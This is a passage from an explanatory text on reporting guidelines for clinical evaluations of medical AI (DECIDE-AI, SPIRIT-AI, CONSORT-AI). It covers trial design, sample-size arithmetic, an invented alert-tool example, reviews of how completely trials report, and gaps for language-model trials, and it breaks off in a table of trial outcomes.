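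To report on safety under DECIDE-AI, authors define in advance what counts as a significant error and explain how they will look for errors. Afterwards they give the rate of each kind, its apparent cause, whether anyone could correct it and how it might have affected care. Errors can come from the recommendations, the software or hardware, or users. Authors report harm separately, including indirect harm. Separate reporting is sensible because a doctor may catch a dangerous recommendation before it affects anyone, while a correct alert about one patient may delay another's care.

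The human factors items cover usability and learning curves. Usability is the extent to which the intended users can achieve their goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction. Evaluators assess it with a recognized standard or framework. To show a learning curve, they plot each user's performance, such as the time taken to reach a decision, against the number of cases that person has handled with the system. If the users who struggle most give up, average performance will rise even if nobody has learned anything. A team can avoid mistaking this rise for learning by following the same users throughout and reporting how many stopped.

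Authors also report how often users agreed with the system, why they departed from its recommendations and whether its advice changed their minds. High agreement is good only if the recommendations are correct. Suppose doctors follow 90 of 100 recommendations, and 15 of the 100 are wrong. Even if all ten they reject are wrong, they still follow five wrong ones. A useful report therefore counts agreement separately for correct and incorrect recommendations.

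If the team changed the system during the study, authors report the date of each change, the reason for it and any difference in results afterwards. The remaining AI-specific items cover the title, whether data and code are available, and any methods used to pursue an ethical goal such as fairness between patient groups.

### Users, comparison groups and changes to the system

The panel debated at length whether users are participants in a study or only part of its setting. It decided that they are participants because researchers collect data about them, such as their satisfaction and their reasons for rejecting the system's advice, and could reasonably ask for their consent. Users' experience can also affect how well the system works.

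The objections to treating doctors as study participants are mostly practical. A hospital may have to obtain consent from dozens of doctors on changing shifts, and the doctors who refuse may be those most likely to dislike the system. Doctors who know researchers are watching may also behave differently. These problems don't outweigh the panel's reasons, because a study of a decision-support system is largely a study of what its users do. The guideline's definition of a participant also allows consent to be waived.

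Comparison groups caused another disagreement. Most of the early studies the team found had one, often the same clinicians working without the system. A comparison group can help researchers estimate the size of an effect and plan a larger trial, but Vasey and colleagues made it optional. They argue that small studies usually have too few patients and users for firm conclusions about efficacy, and that earlier data on ordinary care can often supply the same information. This is reasonable when good earlier data exist, but otherwise even a small comparison group can show that a supposed benefit was already happening without the system.

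The experts also had mixed opinions about changing the system during a study, since results from several versions are hard to interpret. The panel accepted changes in early studies because these studies are often meant to improve the system, as in the IDEAL framework for surgery.

However, each change leaves fewer patients for assessing the version that the team will eventually use, and repeatedly adjusting a system to suit one ward may make it worse for others. The team would be wise to stop making changes some time before the study ends, so that part of the study covers only the final version.

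Some experts also wanted a separate report on human factors, because they thought researchers should study them before live use. The panel kept human factors in the checklist because even a thorough earlier evaluation can miss problems that arise in a clinic. Others complained that the full checklist was too much for one paper. The panel replied that authors could refer to protocols, supplements and earlier publications.

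### Why the checklist omits interpretability and trust

The DECIDE-AI panel left out an item on interpretability, the degree to which a person can understand why a system produced a particular output. Supporters of the item argued that interpretability could increase trust, help clinicians combine the output with their other information and perhaps satisfy regulators. Other experts replied that an output may be valuable even if no one can interpret it. There is also no generally accepted way to measure interpretability.

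The lack of an accepted measure also kept trust off the list. Users adjust their trust as they see a system succeed and fail, and their trust affects how much its advice influences them. Understanding this process could help researchers plan training and decide when to start collecting data in a larger trial. Vasey and colleagues cite both omissions as examples of how consensus methods are conservative. They say both subjects were left out because they need more research, and could be added in a later version.

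The panel may have been too cautious in leaving out an item on trust. It could have modelled one on the ethics item, which authors can satisfy by saying whether they used any specific method and why. Authors could then have chosen their own measures of trust, and reviewers could have compared them. The item on agreement captures some of the same information, because users who increasingly accept wrong recommendations probably trust the system too much, even if their questionnaire answers suggest otherwise.

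### A small study of an alert tool

In this invented example, a hospital tests software that warns doctors when a patient's kidneys may be about to fail, and advises them on drugs that could make things worse. Thirty doctors on two wards use it for eight weeks. The study log records every alert, along with the version that produced it and what the doctor did. These are five of its entries:

| Day | Version | Event | Response |
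|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | A doctor overrides an alert because the patient has had stable kidney disease for years | The team records the reason as "already known" |
| 9 | 1.0 | An alert arrives seven hours late because the laboratory data stopped flowing | Technicians repair the connection and add a fault alarm |
| 16 | 1.0 | A doctor stops a heart drug after a false alert, and the patient becomes breathless but recovers | The team records a harm and reviews the wording of the advice |
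| 29 | 1.1 | The team blocks alerts for stable long-term kidney disease and changes "stop this drug" to "review this drug" | Version 1.0 keeps running silently for comparison |
| 41 | 1.1 | A doctor overrides an alert that proves correct, and a colleague treats the patient the next day | The team records a one-day delay and interviews the doctor |

At the end, the team adds up the entries for each version:

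| | Version 1.0, weeks 1 to 4 | Version 1.1, weeks 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 80 | 50 |
| Alerts that doctors opened | 60 | 42 |
| Opened alerts that doctors followed | 24 | 27 |
| Opened alerts that doctors overrode | 36 | 15 |
| Overrides because the disease was already known | 18 | 2 |
| Alerts delayed by a fault | 3 | 0 |

Doctors followed 40% of the alerts they opened in the first period and 64% in the second. The fall in "already known" overrides suggests that the new version helped. But by week five the doctors also had a month's experience, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The team could have separated the two effects better by updating one ward two weeks before the other.

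In weeks 5 to 8, the silent copy of version 1.0 produced 22 alerts that version 1.1 blocked, and one of them was correct. The update spared doctors 21 false alerts but also blocked the alert for one patient who needed attention. The team should make a medical judgement about whether that is acceptable before going further.

The hospital could justify a larger trial without proof of better health, but it would need evidence that doctors still open most alerts at the end of the study, that the known faults have not returned since they were repaired, and that version 1.1 can stay unchanged. Enough alerts would also need to reach doctors before they noticed the problem themselves. If 12 of the 27 alerts that doctors followed in the second period arrived that early, the tool was changing the care of about three patients a week on two wards. That figure would help the team calculate how many wards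 and weeks a trial needs. If another patient had been harmed after the change in wording, or if doctors had opened fewer alerts each week, another small study would make more sense than a trial.

### An emergency department where use declined

SHAKED is a decision-support system that combines several large language models. The main problem in a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study of the system was that doctors used it less over time. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the study lasted four weeks and included 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a hospital's emergency department. Doctors in one unit had access to SHAKED, and those in the other worked as usual.

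The advice itself seems to have been good. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, though with a sample of that size, the true share of inappropriate outputs could still be about 5%. The researchers detected no adverse events. If roughly half of the patients were in the unit with SHAKED, that result is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 190. Doctors often didn't open the software, so its advice could have affected only some of those patients, and the rate among them could be higher.

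Over the four weeks, use fell from 68% to 30%. Use also declined within shifts. Each additional hour a doctor had worked reduced the odds of opening SHAKED by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). If that rate held, a doctor who used it for half of patients at the start of a shift would use it for about 12% six hours later.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but the figures can't establish that. Doctors late in a shift may have fewer new patients and more handovers to finish, or the department may be more crowded at those hours. Fatigue within a shift also wouldn't explain why use fell from week to week. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which cases they could handle just as well without help. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which fits the last explanation. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would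 need to interview the doctors and compare their answers with the software's records. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) combined usage records and staff interviews for a language-model tool in Kenya.

The comparison group was less informative. Average length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units. The consultation cycle was 9.4 minutes shorter with SHAKED (P = 0.077), which corresponds to a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 minutes shorter to one minute longer. A study would need about 3.4 times as much data to have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of 9.4 minutes, and more if doctors in the same unit tend to work alike. With only one unit in each group, a difference in staffing could also produce or hide such an effect.

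These results don't yet justify a large trial of SHAKED as a general aid for emergency doctors. The hospital would learn more from a second small study, either limited to radiology consultations or with the output shown without an extra click. If doctors stopped opening the software during a large trial, the trial would mostly measure ordinary care, and a finding of no benefit would be hard to interpret.

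### How researchers have used the checklist

*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) checked 19 studies of AI for glaucoma, an eye disease that gradually destroys vision, against DECIDE-AI. Each study scored one point for every item it reported, out of 28 AI-specific subitems and 10 generic items. On average, the studies reported 84.7% of the generic items but only 30.3% of the AI-specific ones. Total scores ranged from 11 to 23 out of 38, and none of the studies cited DECIDE-AI.

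About half of the 19 papers could not have cited DECIDE-AI, because nine came out before it appeared in May 2022. One came out that month and nine came out later. Based on the individual scores, the earlier nine averaged 8.2 AI-specific points out of 28 and the later nine averaged 8.4. That is no sign of improvement, but the last paper dates from June 2023, and many of the later studies had probably finished before the guideline was available.

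The low scores may also partly reflect the choice of studies. Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues treated a study as an early clinical evaluation if its patients had given informed consent. But patients also consent to researchers using their scans to develop a model, and several of the titles suggest work of that sort, such as a comparison of classifiers. If no clinician used the system, there was no user training or changed decisions to report. The review is good evidence that papers on glaucoma AI rarely contain this information, but weaker evidence that live studies leave it out.

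Other researchers have used the guideline even further outside its intended purpose. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* reviewed 5,987 citations, found six eligible studies and used DECIDE-AI to assess their quality, although the guideline's developers say that adherence does not indicate methodological quality. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a study of how language models respond to patients' stated preferences, includes a completed DECIDE-AI checklist, but its cases were written vignettes, and Vasey and colleagues define clinical research as work with actual patients, as opposed to simulated scenarios. The completed checklist also differs from the published one. Its second item is a structured summary instead of intended use, and its last is registration instead of data availability. A journal editor who saw only that the paper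 included a DECIDE-AI checklist could easily mistake the study for a live evaluation.

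## Planning and reporting a randomized trial with SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI

Good results in a small live study don't show whether an AI system made patients better off. The patients treated with it may have been less ill to begin with, or the ward may have been improving anyway. In a randomized trial, the groups differ only by chance apart from the use of the system, and investigators can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

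SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol of a randomized trial of medical AI, and CONSORT-AI covers the report. One team developed both and published them in September 2020 as additions to the checklists for trials in general, SPIRIT 2013 and CONSORT 2010. Readers of the report also need the protocol so that they can notice if, for example, investigators planned to count deaths but reported satisfaction scores instead.

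Neither guideline prescribes a design. Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced SPIRIT-AI in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* to make trials transparent, and left the choice of methods to investigators. A team therefore has to make the main design decisions before either checklist is of much use.

### Randomizing patients, clinicians or hospitals

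The simplest design randomizes individual patients. When a doctor opens a patient's record, the software shows its output only if that patient is in the intervention arm. This design usually needs the fewest patients, but one clinician will often treat people in both arms. Suppose an alert tool warns a doctor ten times that a common painkiller can damage failing kidneys. The doctor may then stop prescribing it to patients in the control arm as well. This effect, called contamination, makes a useful system look less useful than it is.

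A team can avoid most contamination by randomizing clinicians, so that all of a clinician's patients are in the same arm. This is a form of cluster randomization, which assigns whole groups at random. Some contamination may remain, because clinicians talk to each other and cover each other's shifts. Clinicians may also know their arm before they enrol anyone. If those with the system enrol more of the difficult cases because they want help with them, the patients in each arm are no longer comparable. The team can prevent this by enrolling every eligible patient automatically from the hospital's records.

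Randomizing whole wards or hospitals suits a system that changes how a team works together, or that technicians have to install for everyone at once. But with only two hospitals in each arm, one unusually good hospital can determine the result. The SHAKED study, with one emergency unit per group, had the same weakness. In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital eventually gets the system, in a random order. Hospitals may be more willing to join, but because more of them have the system in later months, the analysis has to account for anything else that changed over time.

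In a crossover trial, the same clinicians work with and without the system, in random order. Comparing each clinician with themselves makes the result more precise, but anything a clinician learns from the system in the first half carries over into the second. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, reviewed 74 reports of trials of generative AI systems, nearly all of them language models. Seven used a crossover design.

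Clinicians usually know whether they are seeing the AI's output, whatever the trial design, but investigators can still conceal the assignment from the people who judge the outcomes. This matters most when the outcome is partly a matter of opinion, such as the quality of a note. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 65 trials of medical AI. Two were double-blind, 21 were single-blind and 24 had no blinding. The other 18 reports gave no details about blinding.

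### The comparison and the outcome

Usual care is the natural comparison for a hospital deciding whether to adopt a system, but comparing against it can't show what caused any improvement. If doctors with an AI alert catch more sepsis, a simple reminder to recheck the patient might have done as well. Testing this requires a third arm with the reminder or an existing risk score, and therefore more patients. Martindale and colleagues reviewed 65 trials, and 64 had two arms.

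Usual care can also change during the trial. Half of the reports in Ko and colleagues' review were about off-the-shelf commercial products, which people in the control arm could probably have used on their own. Trials should at least ask them whether they did. Otherwise, if a trial finds no benefit, investigators won't know whether both arms were using the same chatbot.

The choice of outcome affects how many patients a trial needs and what it can show. Thirteen of the trials in Martindale and colleagues' review tested software that marks suspicious areas during endoscopy. Researchers typically judge such software by how often doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. This process outcome is available as soon as a laboratory has examined the tissue. A trial that counted cancers would take years and need far more patients, but it could show whether the additional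 growths found with the software would ever have caused harm.

A process outcome is a reasonable choice if earlier research has firmly linked it to health, but not if the system can improve it without helping anyone. In a trial of sepsis alerts, for example, doctors who give antibiotics after every alert will raise the share of patients treated promptly, even if many of the extra patients they treat have no infection, so the team would also have to count unnecessary treatment.

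### How many patients the trial needs

Suppose 2.0% of patients suffer a serious complication, and a hospital hopes that a system will reduce this to 1.8%. That would prevent one complication per 500 patients, which could be well worth having if the software costs little to run. Investigators commonly accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. They also want an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, which is the trial's power. The number of patients in each arm is then approximately:

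n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the complication rates in the two arms, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. With rates of 0.020 and 0.018, the term in square brackets is 0.0196 + 0.0177 = 0.0373, and the squared difference is 0.000004. The trial needs about 73,000 patients per arm, or 146,000 in all.

The number is so large because the formula divides by the square of the difference, which is small. If doctors open the system for only half of their patients and the others get no benefit, the expected fall is only from 2.0% to 1.9%, and the trial needs about 300,000 patients per arm. A decline in use like the one in the SHAKED study could therefore leave a trial that had seemed large enough with too few patients to detect the effect.

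The formula also assumes that one patient's outcome says nothing about another's. Patients of the same clinician tend to have somewhat similar outcomes, because they share that clinician's skill and habits, so each additional one adds less information. Investigators who randomize clinicians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the intracluster correlation. ρ is 0 if patients of the same clinician are no more alike than patients of different clinicians, and 1 if each clinician's patients all have the same outcome. With 94 patients per clinician and a ρ of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 93 × 0.01 = 1.93, so the trial needs nearly twice as many patients. The table adds an invented example with hospitals.

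| Unit that chance assigns | Patients per unit | ρ | Design effect | Patients per arm | Units per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1 | Not applicable | 1 | 73,000 | 73,000 |
| Clinician | 94 | 0.01 | 1.93 | 141,000 | 1,500 |
| Hospital | 5,000 | 0.001 | 6.00 | 439,000 | 88 |

When clusters are large, even a small correlation between patients of the same clinician can substantially increase the number of patients a trial needs. Following more patients per clinician helps only up to a point. At a ρ of 0.01, one clinician's patients never provide more information than 100 independent patients would, so this trial needs more than 730 clinicians per arm even if each of them treats thousands of people.

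The same arithmetic helps a team decide whether avoiding contamination justifies a larger sample. If patients in the control arm receive 28% of the benefit through contamination, the difference between the arms shrinks to 72% of its true size. The required sample then grows by a factor of 1/0.72², or 1.93, the same increase as from randomizing clinicians. With less contamination, randomizing patients requires a smaller sample than randomizing clinicians, but the result will still understate the benefit. Investigators could estimate contamination from the earlier live study, for instance by checking whether doctors' prescribing also changed for patients they had received no alert about.

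A team can make a trial smaller by enrolling patients at higher risk. Detecting a fall from 10% to 9%, the same relative reduction, takes about 13,500 patients per arm before allowing for clusters. However, the result may not apply to patients at lower risk. Another option is to use a process outcome, since detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,600 patients per arm. Assuming a larger effect than the team has reason to expect also reduces the calculated sample size, but it makes the trial uninformative.

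Most published trials are too small to detect modest effects on rare outcomes. The median trial had 100 participants in Ko and colleagues' review and 186 in Martindale and colleagues' review, where 39 of the 65 trials took place at a single centre. A trial of that size, with 93 patients in each arm, has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in an outcome from 50% to 70% of patients. But a trial would need about 380 patients per arm to have the same chance of detecting an effect on a complication that affects 2% of patients, even if the system eliminated it. Small trials can still be useful for outcomes that change a lot, such as the time doctors take to write a note.

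### How the two guidelines were made

Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) presented CONSORT-AI in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. In May 2019 they found 316 registered trials of medical AI, of which 62 were complete and only seven had published results, so they had few examples to work from. They drew up 29 candidate items from these trials, other literature and expert advice. In a Delphi survey, 103 experts then rated the items and proposed 12 more. Thirty-one people met in Birmingham in January 2020 to discuss and vote on every item. An item needed 80% of the vote to be included.

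The group included 14 items in CONSORT-AI and 15 in SPIRIT-AI. In the first CONSORT-AI vote, the item on poor or missing input data received 77%, which was one vote short of acceptance with about 30 people voting. The group reworded the item and accepted it with 97% in a second vote.

The guidelines are therefore based more on what experts expected to go wrong than on experience with finished trials. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to prevent poor reporting as early as possible. They also note that their search left out "clinical decision support systems" and "expert systems", terms common in the 1990s, and that the group did not actively discuss these older systems. This omission is odd, since they say the older systems share risks with recent ones.

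### What a CONSORT-AI report contains

Under CONSORT-AI, authors state in the title or abstract that the intervention involves AI, along with the type of model and its purpose. In the introduction, they explain where it fits into the patient's care and who is meant to use it. The same software might replace a doctor's judgement, support it or settle a disagreement between two doctors, and a trial of one use gives little evidence about the others.

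As in DECIDE-AI, investigators state eligibility criteria for input data as well as for participants. Excluding patients with unreadable scans after randomization can bias the comparison between arms. In a hypothetical trial of a system with no effect, each arm has 1,000 patients, including 100 with unreadable scans. These 100 are sicker, and 10% of them have a complication, compared with 2% of the others. The control arm has 28 complications, a rate of 2.8%. If investigators drop the patients with unreadable scans from the AI arm only, its rate is 2.0%, and the system seems to have prevented more than a quarter of complications. Checking scans before randomization avoids this problem because patients with unreadable scans are then excluded from both arms.

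The next item covers integration, meaning what each site needed to run the system, such as a particular scanner, special computers or a cloud connection. It also covers any changes to the algorithm for individual sites. If developers retrained a model on each hospital's data, the trial tested the retraining as well as the model, and a hospital that installs the software without retraining it can't expect the same results.

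Under CONSORT-AI, authors state which version of the algorithm they tested, whether it changed during the trial, and whether earlier studies used the same version. Readers can then judge whether earlier evidence applies to the system in the trial, and hospitals can check whether the product on sale is the version tested.

Three items concern how data reach the system:

- how staff acquired, selected and processed the data
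- how they identified and dealt with poor or missing data, and what happened to the patients affected
- what part users played in preparing the data, and what expertise and training they needed

The third of these helps to explain errors. If a doctor has to mark the area of a tissue slide that the software will analyse, a wrong result may come from the marking or from the model, and readers can't tell which unless they know the instructions. Authors should give the same information about poor data in the control arm where relevant, because a bad scan also hinders a radiologist working without AI.

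The trial report should then specify the output, which could be a diagnosis, a probability, an alarm or an action such as a change in the rate of a drug infusion, and explain how it contributed to decisions. Liu and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the likelihood of skin cancer. The report should state the likelihood at which doctors were supposed to remove the lesion, and any departures from that plan. Without this information, a hospital could buy the same software, set another threshold and get a different result.

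The group included an item on performance errors, cases in which the AI fails to perform as the investigators expected, because it was concerned about safety. Invisible changes to an image may completely alter a model's output, and a fault in widely used software can affect many patients at once. A good average result can also hide a group of patients for whom the system regularly fails. Under this item, investigators report how they looked for errors and what they found, or explain why they didn't look. Liu and colleagues encourage investigators to compare error rates between groups of patients, but the item doesn't require it. It arguably should, because those comparisons show which patients the system might harm.

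Finally, authors state whether and how others can obtain the system or its code, though they can satisfy this item by saying that it is unavailable. A duty to share would be stronger, but a company could hardly have accepted one for a commercial product. Readers at least learn when nobody outside the company can check the result.

### Where SPIRIT-AI differs

Most SPIRIT-AI items apply the CONSORT-AI requirements to a planned trial. In the protocol, authors state which version of the system they will use and how they plan to look for errors. SPIRIT-AI also has one item that CONSORT-AI lacks, on existing evidence about the system. Authors describe any earlier validation, published or not, and consider whether its use, setting and patients were similar to those in the planned trial. If there was none, they can say so.

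At this point, an ethics committee can check whether a team has completed the earlier stages. If the protocol for a sepsis trial cited only the developer's test on stored records, the committee would see that no other hospital had tried the model and could ask for a silent run before any patient takes part. But its members would need to know enough about AI to ask, because the guideline sets no minimum amount of evidence.

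### Why the guidelines left out systems that keep learning

Some AI systems can keep training on new data while in use, so their performance may change over time. The group discussed these systems at length but left them out of both guidelines because the field was at an early stage, had no tangible examples in health care and could be addressed in a later version.

That was a sensible decision in 2020, when any rules would have been guesswork. A deeper problem is that a one-year trial of a system that changes every week averages the results of about 50 slightly different systems, and possibly none of them is the one in use when the report appears. Investigators could instead treat the whole procedure for updating the system as the intervention, including how the system learns and which checks stop a harmful change. They would then need to report that procedure as precisely as a version number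 is supposed to identify a system.

Commercial language models have since created a related problem in ordinary trials. These models don't necessarily learn from each patient, but their suppliers replace or adjust them, often at short intervals and, as Ko and colleagues note, without publishing a list of changes. The system can therefore change during a trial even if the investigators never intended to test a changing one. Cruz Rivera and colleagues had warned that even small software changes could seriously affect safety, and called for developers to document each change by version.

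### Two reviews of how completely trials report

Martindale and colleagues checked 65 trials from the two years after CONSORT-AI appeared. The median report satisfied 90% of the guideline's 51 items, 14 for AI and 37 for trials in general. Only ten reports mentioned using CONSORT-AI. Of the 52 journals that published the trials, two required the guideline and one recommended it.

Ko and colleagues searched for trials published up to April 2026 and found much less reassuring results. The share of reports that fully covered an item ranged from 0% (handling of poor or missing data) to 98.6% (stating the intended use in the title or abstract). Nine of the 74 reports cited CONSORT-AI. The table shows both reviews' results for the AI items.

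| What authors should report | Martindale and colleagues, 65 trials | Ko and colleagues, 74 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI and type of model | 89% | 86% |
| Intended use, in title or abstract | 100% | 99% |
| Place in patient care and intended users | 98% | 80% |
| Eligibility of participants | 98% | 89% |
| Eligibility of input data | 74% | 4% |
| Integration at each site | 98% | 28% |
| Version of the algorithm | 20% | 23% |
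| How staff acquired and selected input data | 97% | 12% |
| Handling of poor or missing data | 63% | 0% |
| Users' part in handling data, and expertise | 97% | 34% |
| Output | 100% | 95% |
| Contribution to decisions | 100% | 51% |
| Performance errors | 77% | 36% |
| Access to the system or code | 42% | 42% |

Both reviews can be right, partly because the 90% is a median across whole reports, and most of the 51 items are routine but all count equally. A report could omit the algorithm version, access to the code, the handling of poor data, any analysis of errors and the location of the protocol, and still satisfy 46 of 51 items, or 90%. Without those five items, another hospital might be unable to repeat the trial or to know when the system fails.

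Scoring rules also differed. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as satisfied if it didn't apply to the trial, while Ko and colleagues left such cases out of the calculation. Ko and colleagues also turned each requirement in CONSORT-AI's explanatory text into a separate question and gave credit for an item only if a report answered all the applicable questions. When they instead averaged the share of questions answered, the figures rose from 12% to 46% for acquiring and selecting data and from 34% to 69% for users' part in handling data. The item on poor data, which had eight questions, rose only to 5%, so strict scoring doesn't explain why reports omitted it.

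Some of Ko and colleagues' judgements were harsh. If patients could type whatever they liked into a chatbot, the reviewers scored the selection of input data as unreported because the investigators had left it to users. But investigators who report that patients typed freely have described how the system got its data, even if a reader dislikes the method.

Martindale and colleagues may have scored some items generously. They didn't require the abstract to state the type of model, although this is part of the item. Liu, the lead author of the CONSORT-AI paper, was one of the two people who scored the AI items. She knew what each item was supposed to mean, but also had some interest in showing that authors could comply with the guideline.

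The reviews' results are similar for the two items about identifying and obtaining the system. About four in five reports lacked adequate version information, and more than half lacked a statement of whether others could access the system. These omissions are probably real and common, because the figures come from different trials, reviewers and scoring methods. Authors could correct both by adding two sentences.

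Requiring a checklist may help, but the evidence is indirect. In Martindale and colleagues' review, the median score was 96% for reports that mentioned using CONSORT-AI and 84% for those that mentioned no guideline. In Ko and colleagues' review, reports that cited CONSORT-AI covered 64% of the applicable AI items, and the rest covered 47%. Careful authors are more likely to cite a guideline, so the checklist may explain only part of the difference. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger review of the general CONSORT guideline that covered 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reports on 25 of 27 items, but Hopewell and colleagues note that this doesn't prove causation either.

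### Items that fit language models badly

For a system that reads scans, investigators can define poor input in advance, such as an image below a certain resolution. A language model usually receives a question that someone has just typed, which may be vague or leave out the most important symptom, and nobody can screen it beforehand. Ko and colleagues therefore distinguish between cases where authors ignored a requirement and cases where the requirement doesn't fit the technology.

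For the item on poor data, they suggest that trial authors define which inputs users must not submit, such as information that identifies a patient, and report how they prevented this. This is only partly convincing, because protecting privacy doesn't address symptoms that users leave out. In the British chatbot experiment, participants often gave incomplete information. A clinician could read a sample of a trial's conversations and count how often the user left out a fact that would have changed the advice. Authors could then report a rate of poor input for a chatbot much as they do for a scanner.

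Version numbers have a similar weakness, since "GPT-4" refers to several models released at different times. A complete product may also include a second model that searches a hospital's documents, and a system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions the developer gives the model before the user types anything. Only 20 of the 74 reports gave the system prompt. How investigators access the model also matters, because a company's website may add hidden instructions or a web search that a direct software connection doesn't have.

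Settings can change results even when the model stays the same. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation in which researchers gave GPT-4o each of four emergency cases 250 times at five levels of temperature, a setting that controls how much the answers vary. When the cases included physical examination findings, the leading diagnosis was correct 100% of the time at a temperature of 0 and 89.4% at 1. The average number of different diagnoses across repetitions rose from 4.5 to 26.25. Four cases are too few to estimate accuracy in practice, but enough to show that authors should report temperature, which has no item in CONSORT-AI.

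Trial reports on tools for patients and other laypeople had another gap. Only 6 of 38 fully explained how the output contributed to decisions, compared with all 23 reports on tools for clinicians. Many tools for laypeople only provide information, which may have made it seem that there was no decision to describe. A patient who reads that a symptom is harmless may decide not to see a doctor, so a report should say what users were told to do with the answers and, if possible, what they did.

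### The 2025 revisions and newer guidance

CONSORT 2025 replaced the 2010 list for trials in general. It has 30 items, and several of the new ones are useful for AI, though they apply to every kind of treatment. Authors now report how the intervention and the comparison were delivered, including whether people adhered to them, which in an AI trial would cover how often doctors opened the software. Authors also give eligibility criteria for sites and for those who deliver the intervention, explain how they assessed harms and describe how they handled missing data. *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* updates the list for protocols, and the developers aligned the wording of the two lists.

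These revisions did not change the AI items. Hopewell and colleagues say that they will work with the developers of existing extensions to align them with the revisions, and that authors should use the current versions until then. Authors who fill in both checklists for an AI trial have the small inconvenience of matching the items themselves, because CONSORT-AI's numbering follows the 2010 list. For example, CONSORT-AI has six items under number 5, which was the description of the intervention. That description is now number 13, and number 5 covers funding and conflicts of interest.

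No replacement for SPIRIT-AI or CONSORT-AI seems close. The EQUATOR Network catalogues reporting guidelines for health research and registers those in preparation. In August 2026, neither its list of *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials* nor the corresponding list for trial protocols included a revision of the AI guidelines or an extension for language models. A team may be working on a revision without having registered it, but the original guidelines took 16 months from registration to publication.

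Newer guidance for language models is separate from the trial guidelines. TRIPOD-LLM, for studies that develop or evaluate these models, covers the model's name, version, last training date and any later tuning. MI-CLAIM-GEN, a checklist for research on generative models, covers a product's additional components, such as a model that retrieves documents. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) is an international consensus guideline from February. Foundation models are the large general models on which many products rely. The EQUATOR Network's list for other study designs also includes a project on foundation models in gastrointestinal endoscopy.

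Investigators reporting a language-model trial that randomizes clinicians could thus reasonably consult four checklists, CONSORT 2025, its extension for cluster trials, CONSORT-AI and TRIPOD-LLM. That is a lot for one paper, and many investigators will probably skip some. Most of what CONSORT-AI lacks would fit on one supplementary page: the exact model and the system's other components, the dates of use, the means of access, the system prompt and the settings. Investigators should write that page before the trial and save a copy of every component they are allowed to keep, because a supplier may have withdrawn the model by the time a reader asks for it.

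## What randomized trials of medical AI have found

Most published randomized trials of medical AI report a favourable main result, but it usually concerns what clinicians found or did. A minority of trials measured what happened to patients, and many of all the trials took place at a single hospital. Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from software that marks suspicious areas on an image, as in breast cancer screening. Systems that send doctors risk scores or suggestions have had more mixed results, partly because doctors often ignore this output.

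### Registered studies at each stage

By the end of April 2026, Rokach had identified 8,532 AI studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register of clinical research. In about three in five, the software could not affect anyone's treatment, because the study either tested it on stored data (3,259 studies, 38%) or ran it silently on current patients (1,802, 21%). Another 3,368 (39%) gave the software's recommendations to clinicians or patients and measured the effect. At most a few percent studied systems that were already in routine care or operated semi-autonomously, and Rokach's counts of these are inconsistent.

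Only 30.5% of the studies assigned participants at random. The share fell from about 33% in 2018–2019 to 26% in 2021–2023, then rose to about 34% in 2025. The median study enrolled 193 people, and 35% of studies had fewer than 100.

These figures are approximate because language models did most of the sorting from investigators' descriptions. Ear, nose and throat medicine is the largest specialty in the counts, with 1,994 studies against 1,295 for cancer. Rokach attributes this to AI for examining the throat and testing hearing, but a labelling error seems at least as likely. The counts by stage come from a similar procedure.

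Registration also shows only that a study was planned. About 40% of the studies were still recruiting, preparing to start or following up their patients. One of them compares experienced anaesthetists with a program that continuously adjusts a sedative dose during surgical abortions without a doctor approving each change. Trials of such semi-autonomous systems are still rare outside diabetes, which accounts for 125 of the 184.

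Few of the registered trials seem to concern products on the US market. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* links only 34 of the devices to a registered trial. Twelve of these trials had posted results, and three had a patient outcome as the main measure. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search relied on links in FDA's summaries. Manufacturers supply the information for those summaries, so the search could easily miss trials by universities or hospitals. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34 trials the search found. An earlier count, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, covers 691 devices cleared by 2023 and lists randomized trials for six.

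### What reviews of completed trials report

Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, reviewed 86 trials published between January 2018 and November 2023. Seventy (81%) had a favourable main result. The AI arm did significantly better in 65 of these. The other five were non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new method is worse than the existing one by more than a margin set in advance. The median trial analysed 359 patients, and 54 trials (63%) took place at a single centre.

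| Main outcome | Trials | Favourable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic yield or performance | 46 | 35 | Detection rate during colonoscopy |
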